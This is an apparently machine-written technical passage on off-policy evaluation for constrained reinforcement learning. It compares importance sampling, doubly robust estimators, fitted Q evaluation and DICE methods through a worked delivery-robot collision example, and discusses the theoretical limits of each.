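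For the robot, even a perfect critic only reduces the standard error of the cost estimate from 0.085 to 0.083 with 1,000 records, because nearly all the variance comes from whether a risky crossing causes a collision. A critic can help much more with reward. If each fast crossing earns 1, the step-wise estimate of the candidate's return of 9 has a standard error of about 1.1, and a perfect critic reduces it to zero because the reward depends only on the actions. A method that performs very well in tests on reward may therefore do much less to improve estimates of the cost of rare accidents.

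The critic cannot make up for records without a collision either. In such records, the corrections subtract the critic's predictions, so the doubly robust estimate is close to zero on average, however accurate the critic is. Individual estimates can be negative.

Jiang and Li tested the estimator on a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill within 100 steps. It had a lower error than importance sampling and weighted importance sampling for all four candidates, and usually still did when a constant guess replaced the critic. On a sailing task, weighted importance sampling did as well as the estimator for two of the four candidates.

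Rawat's simulation shows the effect of a longer horizon. It includes a weighted doubly robust estimator, which Philip Thomas and Emma Brunskill proposed in 2016. This estimator also divides the weights by their average. Results in the middle column are based on 2,000 trajectories, and those in the last column on 500.

| Estimator | Error, 16 steps | Relative error, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-wise | 1.56 | 2.85 |
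| Step-wise | 0.60 | 2.06 |
| Weighted, step-wise | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 1.24 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.34 | 0.21 |

At 64 steps, the ordinary doubly robust estimator did much worse than the simple weighted one, because the critic's remaining errors were still multiplied by enormous weights. Families in this simulation had some outcome in every period, which favours the weighted estimators more than rare collisions do. The weighted estimators can also fail altogether. In another of Rawat's examples, with a deterministic candidate and 10 steps, 21 of 40 simulated data sets had no trajectory with a positive weight at every step, so the estimators would have had to divide by zero.

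### When the behaviour policy is unknown

If the records come from human drivers or from a controller that did not log its action probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate μ(a|s), for example from how often each action occurs in each state.

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating μ from the same records often gave a smaller error than using the true μ. Suppose the robot was hurried at 100 recorded crossings and, by chance, drove fast at 55 of them instead of the expected 50. With the true ratio of 1.8, the fast crossings would have a total weight of 99, although the candidate would drive fast at only 90 on average. The ratio based on the observed frequency is 0.9/0.55 ≈ 1.64, which gives a total weight of 90.

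*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains this result by showing that estimating μ has a similar effect to adding the doubly robust correction. Letting the estimate depend on earlier states and actions reduces the large-sample variance further, even if the true behavior policy ignored them. But it also increases the bias, which matters in small samples. If a doubly robust estimator has a correct critic, using a longer history doesn't change its large-sample variance.

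These results assume that the evaluator's model of μ can represent the true policy. If it can't, the errors multiply along the trajectory. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that the old policy drove fast with probability 0.55 at every crossing. For p = 0.9, the trajectory-wise estimate would then average 0.067 and the step-wise estimate 0.091, instead of 0.1458. Both are well below the limit, and more records would not correct them. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that in the worst case this bias grows exponentially with the horizon.

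The estimator is called "doubly robust" because, when both the critic and the behaviour policy are estimates, it is still correct in large samples as long as one of them is correct. Rawat tested this with 500 trajectories of 16 steps. With a deliberately wrong behaviour policy, the step-wise estimator was too high by 79 on average. A doubly robust estimator with a good critic had no detectable bias, but its individual estimates were unreliable, with a typical error of 6.4, compared with 0.76 when the behaviour policy was right.

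Recorded trajectories can also mislead if they leave out something that influenced the old policy's choices. If human drivers slowed down on wet roads and nobody recorded the weather, most of the fast crossings in the records would be on dry roads. Neither ratios nor a critic based on the recorded states could correct for this, so the candidate would look safer than it is.

### When the growth is milder

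The variance of importance sampling doesn't always grow exponentially with the horizon H. Jiang and Xie give an error bound that grows with the square root of K^H, where K is the largest ratio of any single action. This factor stays bounded as the horizon grows if K exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/H, which only policies very close to the old one satisfy. This condition is stricter than necessary for the robot, because the variance in that example depends on the mean square of the ratios rather than the largest ratio. The change in p only has to shrink in proportion to 1/√H. On a route with 50 crossings, p = 0.57 would give a mean square weight of about 2.6.

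The mean square weight depends on the total difference between the two policies along the trajectory. If the candidate differed from the old policy at only one crossing, all other ratios would be 1 and the mean square weight would stay at 1.64, however long the route was.

Recent methods use such similarities. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) compares two running policies and uses the data from each to evaluate the other, which reduces the variance where the policies behave alike. Over long horizons, however, the weights can fall to zero, and the method then gives the same result as an ordinary comparison of averages. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) belongs to a line of work that evaluates only policies adjacent to the current one, because general methods, including doubly robust ones, have exponential variance when the records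 don't contain the full state. An owner could use this approach to evaluate a small increase in the robot's speed, but not the jump from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9.

Discounting can also limit the variance of the step-wise estimator. Liu and colleagues prove that this variance grows at most with the square of the horizon if the largest ratio times the discount factor is at most 1, or if the expected cost per step falls quickly enough to offset the growing weights. The first condition is demanding because the robot's largest ratio of 1.8 would require γ to be at most 0.56, and a collision ten crossings later would then hardly count.

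The remaining possibility is to use what the evaluator knows about the environment. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions, in which the recorded actions were chosen at random and the candidate policy always takes the same action. A moderate number of records would be enough to learn what each action does, but the variance of importance sampling still grows exponentially because it treats each sequence of actions as a separate case.

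*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens, 2022) leaves the ratios of some states out of the weight and reports lower variance and better accuracy in four test environments. The robot's collisions depend only on the current and previous actions, so the owner can weight each collision by those two ratios alone. The estimate remains unbiased, and its standard error from 1,000 records falls from 0.085 to 0.022. The records then give about the same precision as 300 runs of the candidate, instead of 20. But the owner must know which ratios are safe to leave out. Leaving out the previous action's ratio as well would lower the average estimate to 0.081, and the infeasible policy would appear to meet the limit.

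## Learned value functions and state-visit ratios

Weighting each of the robot's collisions by two ratios instead of up to ten cuts the standard error by about three quarters, but the owner has to know in advance that earlier actions don't matter. Fitted Q evaluation and state-visit ratio methods learn this kind of structure from the records, without multiplying ratios along a trajectory. The first estimates how much cost follows each action, and the second estimates how often the candidate policy would be in each state compared with the records. But both need records of everything in the state that affects future cost.

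### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a cost critic for the candidate policy by repeated regression. Le and colleagues introduced it under this name as part of their constrained learning algorithm. Its inputs are the candidate policy π, a class F of functions (such as neural networks of a given size), and recorded transitions (s_i, a_i, c_i, s′_i), where s′_i is the next state.

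1. Start with any function Q_0 in F.
2. For each record, compute the target y_i = c_i + γ Σ_a π(a|s′_i) Q_{k−1}(s′_i, a).
3. Let Q_k be the function in F with the smallest mean squared difference between Q_k(s_i, a_i) and y_i.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for k = 1, …, K.
5. Average Σ_a π(a|s_0) Q_K(s_0, a) over the starting states.

Each target adds the recorded cost of one step to the current prediction of the candidate's cost from the next state. The behaviour policy chose the recorded action, but in the prediction the candidate chooses every later action. The evaluator therefore needs no importance ratios and doesn't have to know the behaviour policy.

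Suppose the robot's owner starts with Q_0 = 0. The first regression gives 0.02 for driving fast while hurried and 0 for everything else. In the second, the estimate for driving fast at crossing 9 also includes the expected cost at crossing 10, which is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. Each further iteration adds one more crossing. The estimate for the whole route is 0.0648 after five iterations and 0.1458 after ten, which is the true cost of the policy with p = 0.9.

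These figures assume unlimited data. With 1,000 recorded runs and a critic that stores one number for each crossing, condition and action, the standard error is about 0.022. The estimate falls below the limit of 0.13 in about a quarter of such data sets, compared with three quarters for the trajectory-wise estimator. The owner would need about 7,500 recorded runs to separate the candidate's cost from the limit by two standard errors, instead of 117,000 with the step-wise estimator.

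### The error bound

Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of FQE is at most

√γ/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × [√β × (2e_F + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) × c_max/√(1 − γ)]

where c_max is the largest one-step cost.

β is the concentrability coefficient, which measures the mismatch between the data and the policies an agent could follow. For each number of steps m, let β(m) be the largest factor by which any sequence of policies could make a state and action more common after m steps than they are in the data. Then β is the weighted average (1 − γ)² Σ_m mγ^(m−1) β(m). If the robot's route never ended, records from p = 0.5 would contain each combination of condition and action a quarter of the time. A policy that always drives fast is always in one of them, so β = 4. With records from p = 0.1, only 1 percent of crossings would be fast and hurried, and β would be 100.

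The function-class error, e_F, comes from step 3. For any function in F, the targets in step 2 form a new function, which may lie outside F. The error e_F is the largest distance between such a target function and the closest member of F. If e_F is zero, the class is "Bellman complete".

ε is the sampling error. The number of records required grows roughly as 1/ε², where earlier analyses of related algorithms had 1/ε⁴, and it also grows with the complexity of F. The last term is the error from stopping after K iterations, and it shrinks exponentially.

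The constants are too large for the bound to certify a policy. At γ = 0.99, the leading factor is about 1,000, so with β = 4, a sampling error of 0.001 allows an error of 2 in the cost. If c_max is 1, the iteration term takes about 2,900 iterations to fall below 0.01. The bound is more useful as a list of conditions for an accurate estimate. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) states the same conditions qualitatively, noting that with finite concentrability and Bellman completeness, FQE needs a polynomial number of records that doesn't depend on the number of states.

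### A critic without the relevant state

Suppose the records contain the crossing's number and the robot's action, but not whether the robot was hurried. The critic must then give one prediction for all fast drives at a crossing. Half of these drives in the records happened while the robot was hurried, so the regression predicts an immediate cost of 0.01. The candidate drives fast with probability 0.9 at each of nine crossings where a collision is possible, and FQE predicts

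9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.081

instead of 0.1458. More records only make the estimate converge more closely to 0.081. The infeasible policy appears to be well within the limit.

The owner might test the critic by applying the same method to the old policy, whose cost can be measured directly from the records. The prediction would be 9 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.045, which is exactly right. The critic averages over the old policy's mixture of calm and hurried crossings, so its prediction is right for that policy but wrong for one that is hurried more often.

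In the bound, this failure appears as a positive e_F, since no function of the crossing and action alone can equal both 0.02 and 0. More generally, *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) states that for robots that act on camera images, the critic's input must be sufficient to predict future returns under the candidate. Otherwise, the critic gives the same prediction for situations with different futures. The delivery robot's owner could satisfy this condition by adding the previous action to the input. On a real robot, the missing information is often harder to identify.

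### Regressions that diverge

FQE can also fail when the input is complete and F contains the true value function. Suppose a candidate policy moves from state A to state B and stays there, at no cost. The critic has one parameter θ and predicts θ in A and 2θ in B, so θ = 0 gives the true values. The next state is always B, so the target is 2γθ in both states. If half the records are from A and half from B, the least-squares fit multiplies θ by 1.2γ at each iteration. At γ = 0.99, an initial error grows more than 5,000-fold in 50 iterations, even though each regression is solved exactly.

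Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace this instability to a mismatch between two ways of averaging error. Computing the targets shrinks errors averaged over the states the candidate policy visits, but the regression minimises error averaged over the records, which can enlarge errors in the states the candidate visits most. Enlarging the function class F doesn't reliably help, because F must then also contain the targets of every added function and so can become less complete.

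Their remedy is to weight each record in the regression by the ratio of how often its state and action occur under the candidate to how often they occur in the records. In the two-state example, nearly all the weight would go to B, and the error would shrink. The same weighting would correct the robot's critic from the previous example. At each crossing, fast drives would have a weight of 3.24 while hurried and 0.36 while calm, so the critic would predict 0.018 per fast drive and the total would be 0.1458. But the owner can calculate these weights only if the records show when the robot was hurried.

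The convergence proof requires a convex function class, which excludes standard neural networks of fixed size. The evaluator also has to estimate the weights, which van der Laan and Kallus do with a separate fitting procedure before running FQE. The combined method converges to the right answer if the data cover what the candidate policy would do, one function class contains the true value function, and another contains the true weights. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) uses the same two steps and separates the remaining error into parts due to too few iterations, errors in the weights, and the limits of the function class.

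### Weighting states by how often the candidate visits them

The same weights can estimate the cost directly, without a critic. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, apply importance sampling to single steps instead of whole trajectories. Let w(s) = d^π(s)/d^μ(s) be the ratio of the candidate's visits to state s to the behaviour policy's visits. Then

J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_μ[w(s) × π(a|s)/μ(a|s) × c]

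where the expectation is over the recorded steps, discounted in the same way as d^μ.

After the first crossing, the robot is hurried with probability 0.9 under the candidate and 0.5 in the records, so w is 1.8 when it is hurried and 0.2 when it is calm. A fast drive while hurried has the largest weight, 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. The mean square of the weights at a crossing is 1.64 × 1.64 ≈ 2.69, however long the route is. For whole-trajectory weights, it was 141 over 10 crossings and 5.5 × 10¹⁰ over 50.

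Liu and colleagues give an extreme example in which states form a circle. The behaviour policy usually moves clockwise, and the candidate policy moves anticlockwise just as often. The variance of whole-trajectory weights grows exponentially with trajectory length, but over time both policies visit every state equally often. The state ratio is therefore 1, and each step needs to be weighted only by the ratio for its own action.

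The ratio stays small when different histories lead to the same states. According to the survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), the long-run ratio doesn't grow with the horizon if the effect of the starting point fades exponentially fast. Suppose instead that the robot's battery overheats only after ten fast crossings in a row. The candidate reaches that state in 35 percent of its 10-crossing runs and the old policy in 0.1 percent, so the state has a ratio of 357, the same as the trajectory weight. FQE has the same difficulty. Le and colleagues give the example of a "combination lock" problem, in which only one sequence of actions leads to the goal. The concentrability coefficient can then grow without limit, and FQE needs exponentially many records.

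### Solving for the visit ratio

The evaluator can't count the candidate's visits, because the candidate has not run. But its visits must balance: the agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another state. In the long run, without discounting, this gives the condition

w(s′) = average of w(s) × π(a|s)/μ(a|s) over recorded transitions into s′

On an endless route, the robot always arrives hurried after driving fast. In the records, half of the fast drives began in the calm state and half in the hurried state, so the condition for the hurried state is w(hurried) = 1.8 × [w(calm) + w(hurried)]/2. The average of w over the records is 1, so w(hurried) = 1.8.

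With camera images or continuous speeds, the records rarely contain two transitions into exactly the same state, so the evaluator can't compute this average separately for each state. Liu and colleagues multiply the imbalance by a test function f(s′) and average over all records:

L(w, f) = E_μ[(w(s) × π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − w(s′)) × f(s′)]

The ratio w is correct, up to a constant factor, exactly when L is zero for every f. The algorithm therefore rescales w so that its average is 1 and chooses w to minimise the largest L² that any f in a chosen class can produce. Both w and f can be neural networks. For one standard class of test functions, the maximum over f has a closed form. If the class includes the candidate policy's true value function, a small maximum also guarantees a small error in the estimated value.

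This method requires data from a single behaviour policy with known action probabilities. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) removes that requirement. DICE stands for "distribution correction estimation". Suppose a state and action have probability m in the data and n among the candidate policy's visits. The expression ½mx² − nx is then smallest at x = n/m, the ratio we want. The second term is difficult to estimate because it requires the candidate's visits.

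DualDICE treats x as if it were a one-step cost and introduces a function ν that plays the role of its value function, so that x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)], with a′ chosen by the candidate. The average of x over the candidate's visits then equals (1 − γ) times the average of ν at the start. The algorithm minimises

½E_D[(ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)])²] − (1 − γ)E[ν(s_0, a_0)]

where E_D averages over the data and the candidate chooses a_0. Every term now involves only recorded transitions, starting states and the candidate's own choices. One complication remains, because squaring an expectation over s′ gives a biased result when the data contain a single next state for each record. Nachum and colleagues avoid this by introducing a second function, which turns the problem into another min-max problem and itself converges to the ratio.

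The data can come from several unknown policies, such as successive versions of an agent in training. But the data must contain every state and action that the candidate policy would visit, and the ratio of the candidate's visit frequency to the data's must be bounded. The substitution also requires γ < 1. *GenDICE* (2020) extends the approach to undiscounted problems.

### DICE in constrained learning

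A constrained learner could use these ratios for both reward and cost. Versions of DICE that learn a policy often perform poorly in large continuous problems. Later algorithms stabilised them by omitting the part of the gradient that passes through the next state, and achieved much better returns. However, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) found in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this popular change breaks the cost estimate.

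Kim and colleagues prove that the simplest such algorithm no longer learns a visit ratio. The function it learns corrects the action probabilities within each state but not how often each state is visited. The learned policy can still be good, since copying the recorded actions with these weights requires only the action probabilities. For the robot, however, each collision would have a weight of 1.8 instead of 3.24, so the estimated cost of p = 0.9 would again be 0.081. With η = 100, the learner would lower λ by 4.9 instead of raising it by 1.58.

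Their fix solves a second optimisation problem to recover the missing state ratio, then uses the product of the two corrections to estimate the cost. They report accurate cost estimates and the best results on a standard benchmark for constrained learning from stored data. COptiDICE, the earlier constrained version, avoids this error by keeping the full gradient.

### Combining a critic with a visit ratio

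Tang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, combine a learned value function with a learned visit ratio. The estimate starts with the critic's prediction and adds the critic's one-step errors on the records, weighted by visits:

average of V̂_C(s_0) + 1/(1 − γ) × average of ŵ(s) × π(a|s)/μ(a|s) × [c + γV̂_C(s′) − V̂_C(s)]

The trajectory-wise doubly robust estimator has the same form but uses products of ratios. Its main purpose is to reduce variance, whereas this version reduces bias. In large samples, this version's bias is the product of the ratio's error and the critic's one-step error, averaged over the recorded states, so it is zero if either the ratio or the critic is exact.

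Suppose the owner's critic uses a collision probability of 0.015 instead of 0.02, and the estimated ratio for the hurried state is 1.4 instead of 1.8. The critic alone predicts a cost of 0.109, which is 25 percent too low, and the ratio alone predicts 0.113, which is 22 percent too low. With either estimate, the owner would accept the policy. Combining the critic and the ratio gives 0.138, which is 5.6 percent too low but still above the limit, so the owner would reject the policy.

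The errors don't multiply if both estimates fail completely for the same reason. If neither the critic nor the ratio distinguishes hurried from calm, both estimates and their combination give 0.081. Tang and colleagues also show that the combined estimate has a higher variance than the critic's prediction alone when the starting states and transitions are independent samples. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) develops a closely related estimator, which reduces to plain visit weighting when the critic is zero everywhere.

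### Learned models of the environment

A model-based evaluator learns the probabilities of next states and costs from the records, then runs the candidate policy in a simulator built from them. The robot's owner would count how often fast drives ended in a collision when the robot was hurried, and use that frequency to simulate p = 0.9. With a lookup table, this gives the same answer as FQE. If the records omit whether the robot was hurried, the simulator uses a collision probability of 0.01 for every fast drive and also gives 0.081.

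The methods differ when the state is complex. A simulator has to predict the whole next state and then use that prediction as input for the following step, so errors can accumulate. FQE predicts only future cost and always uses a recorded next state. Deng and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robot arms that choose actions from camera images. On the longest tasks, with up to 520 steps, FQE had a return error of 5.63 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for the best video model of the robot's surroundings.

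These tasks were scored on success, which was common enough to learn from. An error of 5.63 percentage points in a success rate would be far larger than a failure rate of 1 percent. The FQE critic also used a large pretrained vision network. A separate model labelled success in the added recordings with 97.4 percent accuracy, and if failures were rare, its labelling errors alone could outnumber the actual failures.

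Some methods combine a simulator with other estimates. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduces MAGIC, which blends a model-based estimate, the weighted doubly robust estimate, and intermediate estimates that use recorded steps at first and the model afterwards. *DT^2* (2026), a paper on simulators for comparing decisions, instead fits its simulator to FQE estimates of how the policies differ, because the policies' true values are unknown.

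### The experiments of Le and colleagues

The algorithm of Le and colleagues uses FQE several times in each round. It first learns a policy for the current multipliers by fitted Q iteration, which works like FQE but uses the next action with the lowest estimated cost instead of the one the candidate policy would choose. FQE then estimates the learned policy's main cost and each constraint cost. Averaging these estimates over all rounds so far gives the estimated costs of a random mixture of the policies learned.

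To decide whether to stop, the algorithm learns a second policy for the average of the multipliers so far and evaluates it in the same way. It then calculates the highest value the Lagrangian could reach if the multipliers changed and the lowest it could reach if the policy changed. If the gap between these values is small, the algorithm returns the mixture. Otherwise, it increases the multipliers of violated constraints relative to the others, keeping the sum of all multipliers within a fixed bound. With two constraints, each round needs six FQE runs.

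In the frozen-lake task, with 5,000 recorded runs and a 10 percent limit on falls, the gap shrank quickly and steadily. The mixture reached the goal about as often as an agent trained in the simulator without a constraint. It reached the goal more often than the recorded policy and fell less often.

The car-racing task is a harder test because the state is an image of 96 by 96 pixels. The car chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake, and earns reward for covering new parts of the track. Two constraints limit how often it brakes and how far it is from the centre of the lane. Each limit was 75 percent of the level an unconstrained agent reached. A single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, which is the same problem as the robot's missing state, so the critic's input combined three images from different moments.

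The data consisted of about 94,000 transitions, from roughly 5,000 trajectories according to the published paper or 1,500 according to another version. The final mixture met both limits and drove about as well as the unconstrained agent. Only about 10 percent of the policies produced by searching over fixed penalty weights met both limits.

Le and colleagues also tested FQE on its own. For one policy in each task, they compared FQE's estimate of the constraint cost with those from step-wise importance sampling, the doubly robust estimator and its weighted version. They used random subsets of 10 to 100 percent of the data and repeated the test 30 times for each size. On the frozen lake, FQE was about as accurate as the two doubly robust estimators, and its estimate approached the true cost as the data grew. On the racing task, it was much more accurate than all three alternatives.

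Importance sampling failed because the racing policy was deterministic and the recorded runs had up to 469 steps, so hardly any recorded trajectory matched the policy throughout. It therefore typically estimated the cost as 0. Replacing the policy with a slightly random approximation still left large errors. The doubly robust estimators failed because their critic, a learned simulator, could not predict the state accurately several steps ahead.

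The comparison therefore shows that FQE was a better critic than this simulator, but not that it is better than a doubly robust estimator that uses FQE as its critic. The paper mentions that combination but doesn't test it. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes such combinations, with mixed results. In one of its many test settings, adding the doubly robust correction to FQE reduced the relative squared error from 0.0028 to 0.00023. In another, the correction increased the error from 0.029 to 1.4, while the weighted version left the error unchanged.

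### Use in 2025 and 2026

FQE is now common in applied work, partly because it needs only a standard regression method. In the first of the two 2019 settings, a visit-ratio estimator had a relative squared error of 0.29, about 100 times that of FQE. Che, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *AVG-DICE*, still write that density-ratio methods struggle to outperform simpler baselines and often need computationally demanding optimisation. Their method replaces the min-max problem with a regression on discounted importance ratios. It was at least as accurate as the leading alternatives on simulated robots, but its best settings changed substantially with the discount factor. Deng and colleagues chose FQE partly because no one had validated the min-max step on camera images.

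FQE needs tuning too. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) used it as a baseline in six environments and searched 24 configurations. The selected network sizes, penalties on large weights and numbers of iterations differed between environments. An evaluator who has only stored data cannot choose these settings by comparing estimates with the true cost.

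Medical researchers often add safeguards. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) trains three FQE critics from different random starts for each treatment policy, averages them, and also reports a doubly robust estimate. These critics are separate from the one that helped to choose the treatments. Averaging reduces the randomness of training, but all three critics share any error that comes from the records.

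*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) first keeps the 10 percent of trained policies whose states and actions are best represented in the patient records, then picks the one with the highest FQE estimate. The first step is meant to exclude policies whose estimates are high because the critic is extrapolating. The paper also uses a version of FQE that predicts the distribution of returns as well as the mean. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides general principles and convergence results for this approach. Applied to cost, such a method could estimate how often a policy that meets its limit on average would have a very costly episode.

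## Limits that apply to every estimator

Some failures of off-policy evaluation come from the estimator, such as a regression that diverges, but others would affect any estimator. The records may lack actions the candidate policy would take, the horizon may be long, or the critic's function class may treat different states as the same. These difficulties have different remedies. More records of the same kind can in principle offset a long horizon, but they can't make up for an action that is never recorded.

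### Missing coverage

Suppose the robot's old policy drove fast half of the time when calm and never when hurried. The records then contain no collisions, whatever the collision probability is. The candidate policy with p = 0.9 drives fast while hurried at an average of 9 × 0.81 = 7.29 crossings per run, so its cost could be anywhere from 0, if none of these drives causes a collision, to 7.29, if all of them do. The records fit every value in this range equally well. The cost is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

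Importance sampling would again estimate the cost as 0. FQE would too if its critic started at 0, because every regression target would then be 0.

Only outside information can narrow the range. To show that the candidate is feasible, the owner would need to know that driving fast while hurried causes a collision at most 1.78 percent of the time (0.13/7.29 = 0.0178). Crash tests might establish this.

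Even when the support condition holds, low coverage can make an estimate very imprecise. Suppose the old policy drove fast at one in 1,000 hurried crossings. Importance sampling is then unbiased, but the records contain about one such drive per 320 runs and one collision per 16,000. To separate the candidate's cost from the limit by two standard errors, the owner needs about 340 collisions, or about 5.5 million recorded runs.

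Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) give a general version of this argument in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They consider two environments that differ only in the reward at one state, the one most underrepresented in the data compared with the candidate policy's visits. No estimator can tell the environments apart without a record from that state. If a fraction μ of the records come from it, collecting the first such record takes 1/μ records on average.

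### Why this matters more for cost than for reward

The robot's owner has often seen it drive fast while calm, earning a reward of 1 each time, but has never seen it drive fast while hurried. Assuming the reward is the same when the robot is hurried gives the correct return of 9. Assuming the cost is also the same gives an estimated cost of 0, because driving fast while calm never causes a collision.

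Logged data often contain more information about how reward arises than about cost, because the policy that generated them was usually meant to earn reward and avoid cost. The better it avoided cost, the less information the data contain about cost.

Xue and colleagues design their method for data sets that contain no violations, or at most 100 unsafe transitions. They observe that existing algorithms often treat all behaviour in such data as equally safe. In their method, a language model writes a cost function from a plain-language description of the constraint, deliberately marking states near the unsafe ones as unsafe too. The method then checks that the function flags every known unsafe example, and neither too many nor too few safe ones. If the function fails, the language model rewrites it using feedback.

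This helps when the evaluator doesn't know which states are unsafe. The robot's owner, however, knows that collisions are bad but not how often driving fast while hurried causes one. A description of the constraint doesn't include that frequency, and in a simulator fitted to the records it would have to be based on a guess.

### The lowest possible variance

Jiang and Li use the Cramér–Rao bound to work out how accurate the best estimator could be when the records do cover the candidate's behaviour. This standard result gives a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator.

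The hardest case is an environment in which the state is the whole history so far, because the evaluator can't assume that any part of the past is irrelevant. Such an environment is a tree, since two runs that differ at one step never reach the same state again. In the setting considered here, observations and actions are also discrete, there is no discounting, and a reward or cost comes only at the end of each run.

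The unknown quantities are the probabilities of what happens after each history h and action a. A fraction P_μ(h, a) of the records pass through that point, so the variance of the estimated probabilities is inversely proportional to P_μ(h, a). Their effect on the candidate's cost is proportional to P_π(h, a), which enters the variance as a square. With n recorded runs, the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least

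(1/n) × Σ P_π(h, a)²/P_μ(h, a) × Var(V_C(s′) | h, a)

The sum runs over all histories and actions, with an added term for the random starting state. For a completed run, V_C(s′) is its cost. Because P_π/P_μ is the trajectory weight up to that point, the squared weights appear in the bound even though the derivation assumes no particular estimator. In a tree, the large variance of importance sampling is therefore due mostly to the problem rather than the estimator.

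The doubly robust estimator's variance equals this bound if its critic is exact. Real critics have errors, but the variance tends to approach the bound as those errors shrink.

The bound depends on what the evaluator already knows. If the robot's owner knows that only the crossing's number and the robot's condition matter, the owner can treat many histories as the same state and pool their records. Jiang and Li also analyse this easier case. The table shows the same calculation for the robot with 1,000 runs from p = 0.5.

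| Route | True cost at p = 0.9 | Lowest standard error, whole history | Lowest standard error, known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 crossings | 0.146 | 0.083 | 0.022 |
| 50 crossings | 0.794 | about 1,600 | 0.050 |

On the short route, FQE with a lookup table comes close to the lower figure of 0.022. On the long route, 1,000 runs give a reasonable estimate if the owner knows the state, but are useless if the owner assumes nothing about it. A long horizon is therefore much less of a problem when the effects of early actions fade quickly and the evaluator knows which actions still matter.

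The bound applies only to unbiased estimators. An estimator that always returns 0.1 has zero variance, and less extreme biased estimators can also fall below the bound. Jiang and Li are wary of gaining accuracy through assumptions, because every assumption made during evaluation makes the result less credible. They accept strong assumptions during training, where a mistake might only produce a poor candidate policy, but the same mistake in evaluation could hide that the policy is poor.

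### Function classes that contain the right answer

A critic that can't represent the true cost gives a biased estimate. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that even when a critic can represent it, a moderate amount of data with good coverage is not enough for an accurate estimate.

A linear critic predicts value as a weighted sum of d known features. If such a sum can represent every policy's value function exactly, and the data cover all directions in the feature space as evenly as possible, ordinary regression works well for a single decision. Under the same assumptions, any method can still need on the order of (d/2)^H records when there are H steps.

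The proof uses an environment with m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. The records contain only the ordinary states. The special state's features are the sum of m ordinary feature vectors divided by √m, which forces its value to be √m times the value that these vectors share. One action leads from every state to the next step's special state, so the special state's value grows by a factor of √m with each step back from the end.

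Only the rewards at the last step of the records are informative. They are +1 or −1 at random, with a mean of either 0 or m^(−H/2). The candidate starts in the special state, where its value is 0 if that mean is 0 and 1 otherwise. With 8 features and 10 steps, the two means differ by 1/1,024. Distinguishing them takes on the order of a million records, and each further step multiplies that number by four.

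This result is partly about coverage, because the special states never appear in the records. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that covering the features may be the wrong condition. They therefore construct a problem in which the data cover every reachable state and action well, with a concentrability coefficient of at most 16. The evaluator also knows that the true value function is one of two candidates.

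In this problem, the candidate policy's first action leads to a random state from a subset of a large set. That state leads to outcome X with probability α and to a neutral outcome otherwise. States outside the subset lead to outcome Z with probability β, but no policy can reach them. The records sample the whole set evenly, and the evaluator doesn't know which states belong to the subset.

| | Share of states in the subset | α | β | X in the records | Z in the records |
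|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Environment 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If X were a collision, the candidate would be twice as dangerous in the second environment, but both environments would produce the same frequencies in the records. Rewards don't help because the data include none from Z. To tell the environments apart, the evaluator needs several records of the same state, and these become rarer as the number of states grows. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records must grow at least with the cube root of the number of states, and a robot that acts on camera images has a practically unlimited number of states.

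A few runs of the candidate would settle the question, because they pass only through the hidden subset. The difficulty arises because the data include irrelevant states, a problem Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. They prove a similar result for data from a mixture of real policies, where the number of records must grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon.

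### Whole trajectories as data

In Foster and colleagues' problem, each record is a single transition. A complete trajectory would connect the first action to its outcome and reveal α, but Jia and colleagues show that complete trajectories are not enough in general. In their problem, a single policy produces the data, there are two actions and two possible value functions, and the concentrability coefficient grows only as H³. Evaluating the candidate policy can still require a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with H.

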